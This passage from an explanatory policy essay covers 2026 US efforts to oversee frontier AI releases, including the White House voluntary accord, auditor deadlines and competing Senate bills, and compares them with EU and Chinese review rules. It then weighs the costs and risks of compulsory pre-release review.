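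At the government's request, OpenAI first limited its next release, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners and put off the full public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 26 June that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". The law didn't require OpenAI to comply, but Anthropic's best models had by then been offline for two weeks. On 4 August Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats wrote to the administration to complain about its handling of both companies. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, calls that handling haphazard. By the time the senators wrote, officials had finished the framework, which they kept secret.

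### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The signed text makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and allows that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

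The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Each company now has until 31 December to form an internal team that monitors the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor to do the same. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

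The auditors are to start work before the standards are due, so at first each will have to decide what to check. Each company also chooses its own auditor, which makes it easy to pick a lenient one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is a good one, though she runs a firm that sells accredited assessments of this kind and would gain if auditors had to be accredited. A bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require large frontier developers to have independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

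An auditor under the accord can advise the company that hired it. If the company ignores the advice, the accord gives no one else the power to delay the model.

### Bills in Congress

On the day of the signing, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*), which would have made pre-release review compulsory. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release and put a safety plan in place. They would also have to report security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

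Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz said the bill would give the board and the department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws. His objection blocked the shortcut but did not defeat the bill in a vote. Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing the bill, which has not become law.

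Warner's bill is easy to confuse with two others. Earlier in September the Senate blocked a "kill switch" bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, for which the Republican John Kennedy had also sought unanimous consent, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. In July Warner had introduced a milder bill of his own, the Secure A.I. Development Act. It would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release and fine those that don't $100,000 a day or more, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The NSA could offer guidance on what it found but could not withhold approval or order a repair, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains.

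The oldest of these proposals is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It went to Cruz's committee on 29 September 2025. The bill would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Hawley has called it "pretty modest". A year after it went to committee, the two senators were still pressing for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

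Cruz was also working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. In early September, people following the talks thought it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. The draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The power to block models went further than Warner's draft. The talks had stalled by 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, although Cruz told the Senate that day that he was still working on the bill.

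| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Strongest power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Take part in an Energy Department evaluation | Forbid, if the developer won't take part |
| Warner, July 2026 | Give the NSA the weights 21 days ahead | Delay |
| Warner, September 2026 | Give a safety board access 45 days ahead and meet its standards | Attach conditions |
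| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune draft | Meet a duty of care | Forbid |

### Europe and China

The European Union has made some of this compulsory. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission can learn about a model during training. The developer must also test the model (including with adversarial attacks), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

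The EU sets conditions for a model before its release, but no European official has to approve it. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal order has little effect once a developer has published a model's weights.

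Since August 2023, China has required anyone who offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people to first carry out a security assessment and file with the cyberspace authorities. The service can't lawfully open to the public until the filing is complete. The authorities had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, so their power to block releases hasn't kept the market small.

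Despite the name, the assessment is mostly about content. A standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with material that violates "core socialist values". The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and the service passes if 90% of its answers are acceptable. This threshold may be workable for policing ordinary conversation, but it would be nearly useless for testing safeguards against cyberattacks, since an attacker needs only one method that works. The Chinese rules show that a government can review hundreds of AI products before release, but they provide little evidence about whether such a review finds security flaws.

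| Regime | Strongest power | What backs it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Advise | The developer's consent |
| White House accord | Advise | The companies' promises |
| Orange Book | Attach conditions | Government purchasing |
| EU rules on general-purpose AI | Forbid, after release | Fines and access to the EU market |
| 2026 US pathogen policy | Forbid | Federal research money |
| US export controls | Forbid, for foreign nationals | Criminal and civil penalties |
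| China's filing rules | Forbid, before release | Permission to operate |

### Whether developers take part unforced

Supporters of compulsory review argue that some developers of dangerous models won't volunteer for it, and that preventing harm is worth the delay. Opponents answer that the delay does more harm than supporters admit, that large firms gain from rules small ones can't afford to follow, and that officials will abuse the power.

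Voluntary cooperation is more common than one might expect. Five developers have agreements with CAISI, six companies signed the accord, and flu researchers kept to their own pause until January 2013. But people also decline when they can. The NSA offered to advise American weapons programmes that asked, and most designs went ahead without its advice. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI when it was published in 2025. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 is weak evidence of willingness to cooperate, given what had just happened to Anthropic.

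High participation isn't enough, because one unreviewed model can do the damage. If ten developers each independently have a 90% chance of taking part, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. Voluntary participants can also leave, and the temptation to do so grows with the money at stake. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's September bill, asked whether companies approaching the biggest share offerings in history would really regulate themselves at the expense of their own value.

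Legal compulsion also has limits. The United States can fine a company that sells there, but it can't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights abroad. And a developer can obey a law while helping as little as possible. A law couldn't easily require the close cooperation that OpenAI gave UK AISI on ChatGPT Agent, but it could set a minimum and leave developers free to offer more, as they do now. Supporters of compulsion have the better case, at least for American developers of the most capable models.

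### What delay costs

A compulsory review is worthwhile if

p × H > d × c

where p is the chance that the review leads to the repair of a weakness that would otherwise have caused harm, H is the cost of that harm, d is the number of days the review adds, and c is the cost of each day. Suppose, with invented figures, that each day costs $20 million in lost sales and benefits to users, and that the possible harm is $50 billion. A review that adds 45 days costs $900 million, so p has to be above 1.8%. If most of the review runs alongside the company's own final tests and adds only 10 days, p has to be above 0.4%.

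The required chance depends heavily on whether officials can start before the developer has finished. Warner's 45 days is a notice period, and a company could avoid most of the delay by handing over a nearly final model. It would then have to show officials any later changes, or they would be reviewing an outdated version.

Cutting off access to a model also harms defenders. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks in June, while attackers kept working. This is a strong argument against making trusted partners wait for officials, as Executive Order 14409 does. It is a weaker argument against review itself, since officials could test a model while defenders use it under restrictions.

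Cruz made a broader version of the objection when he described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China. A delay for American companies helps foreign rivals if those rivals face none. But China requires developers to file before they offer a service to the public, and those developers have stayed within months of the American leaders on cyber tests. Their experience suggests a review lasting weeks doesn't determine who leads, although Chinese developers can publish weights abroad without waiting for a filing at home.

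### Whether large firms gain

A review takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a developer with revenue of $10 billion loses 0.05% of it and one with $10 million loses half. The Orange Book's paperwork had some of this effect. This difference is also a reason to be wary when the largest companies ask for rules. Two companies that can afford to comply have called for them. OpenAI has told Congress that it wants national safety regulation, and Anthropic says that strong rules should apply equally to all frontier developers.

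Legislators can avoid much of the problem by exempting small developers. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model is unlikely to face the EU's heavier duties, since few companies can pay for the 10²⁵ operations that trigger them. Warner's July bill instead covers models by what they can do. This is fairer in principle, because a cheap model can be dangerous, but it is harder on small firms, which would have to test a model to find out whether the law applied to them.

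The voluntary system favours large firms too, perhaps more strongly. Developers that officials didn't brief can't tell whether the secret August framework covers them. Anthropic could fly a technical team to Washington within a day or so of the June letter and meet officials daily. A company with 20 employees might not have survived the same letter. Under a published law with a clear threshold, such a company could at least tell whether it was covered.

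### Whether officials might abuse the power

The June case is the best evidence for this fear. Officials acted within hours, on a report they did not publish. They acted against a company that was in litigation with another department, and took no action against its rivals. None of that proves bad faith, since an official who believed that anyone could now use Mythos 5 to attack a bank would also have acted fast. But under this procedure, outsiders could not tell an honest mistake from favouritism or revenge.

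The case does not straightforwardly support opponents of compulsory review, because it happened under a voluntary system. The order had disclaimed any power to license models, yet the government forced two off the market using a law written for other purposes. Without a review statute, officials therefore keep a power to forbid models that has few limits. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Defense One (*Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*) that the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but under a clear, rules-based process that applies across the industry. Anthropic takes nearly the same view, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statute "grounded in technical facts".

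A new law could still make matters worse. It would give future officials power over every developer, including those whose chatbots embarrass them, and officials could still use export controls for the same purpose unless Congress stated that the new law replaces them. The choice of agency matters too. Warner's July bill would send the weights of every frontier model to the NSA, which has its own uses for software flaws and would become an attractive target for thieves. His September bill would give the job to a civilian board, which would reduce the risk that the reviewer exploits flaws for its own purposes, but not the risk of theft.

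Cruz's demand for independent judges is compatible with compulsory review, and meeting it would improve Warner's bill. The law could require every developer above the threshold to let officials test its models, but an official who wanted to forbid a release would have to give written reasons, show that the danger went beyond what rival products already allowed, and persuade a judge within days. In an emergency, the ban could start at once but would lapse unless the judge confirmed it. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. A judge with a week to decide could have seen Amazon's report, heard that Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced the same exploit, and asked the Commerce Department what other evidence it had.
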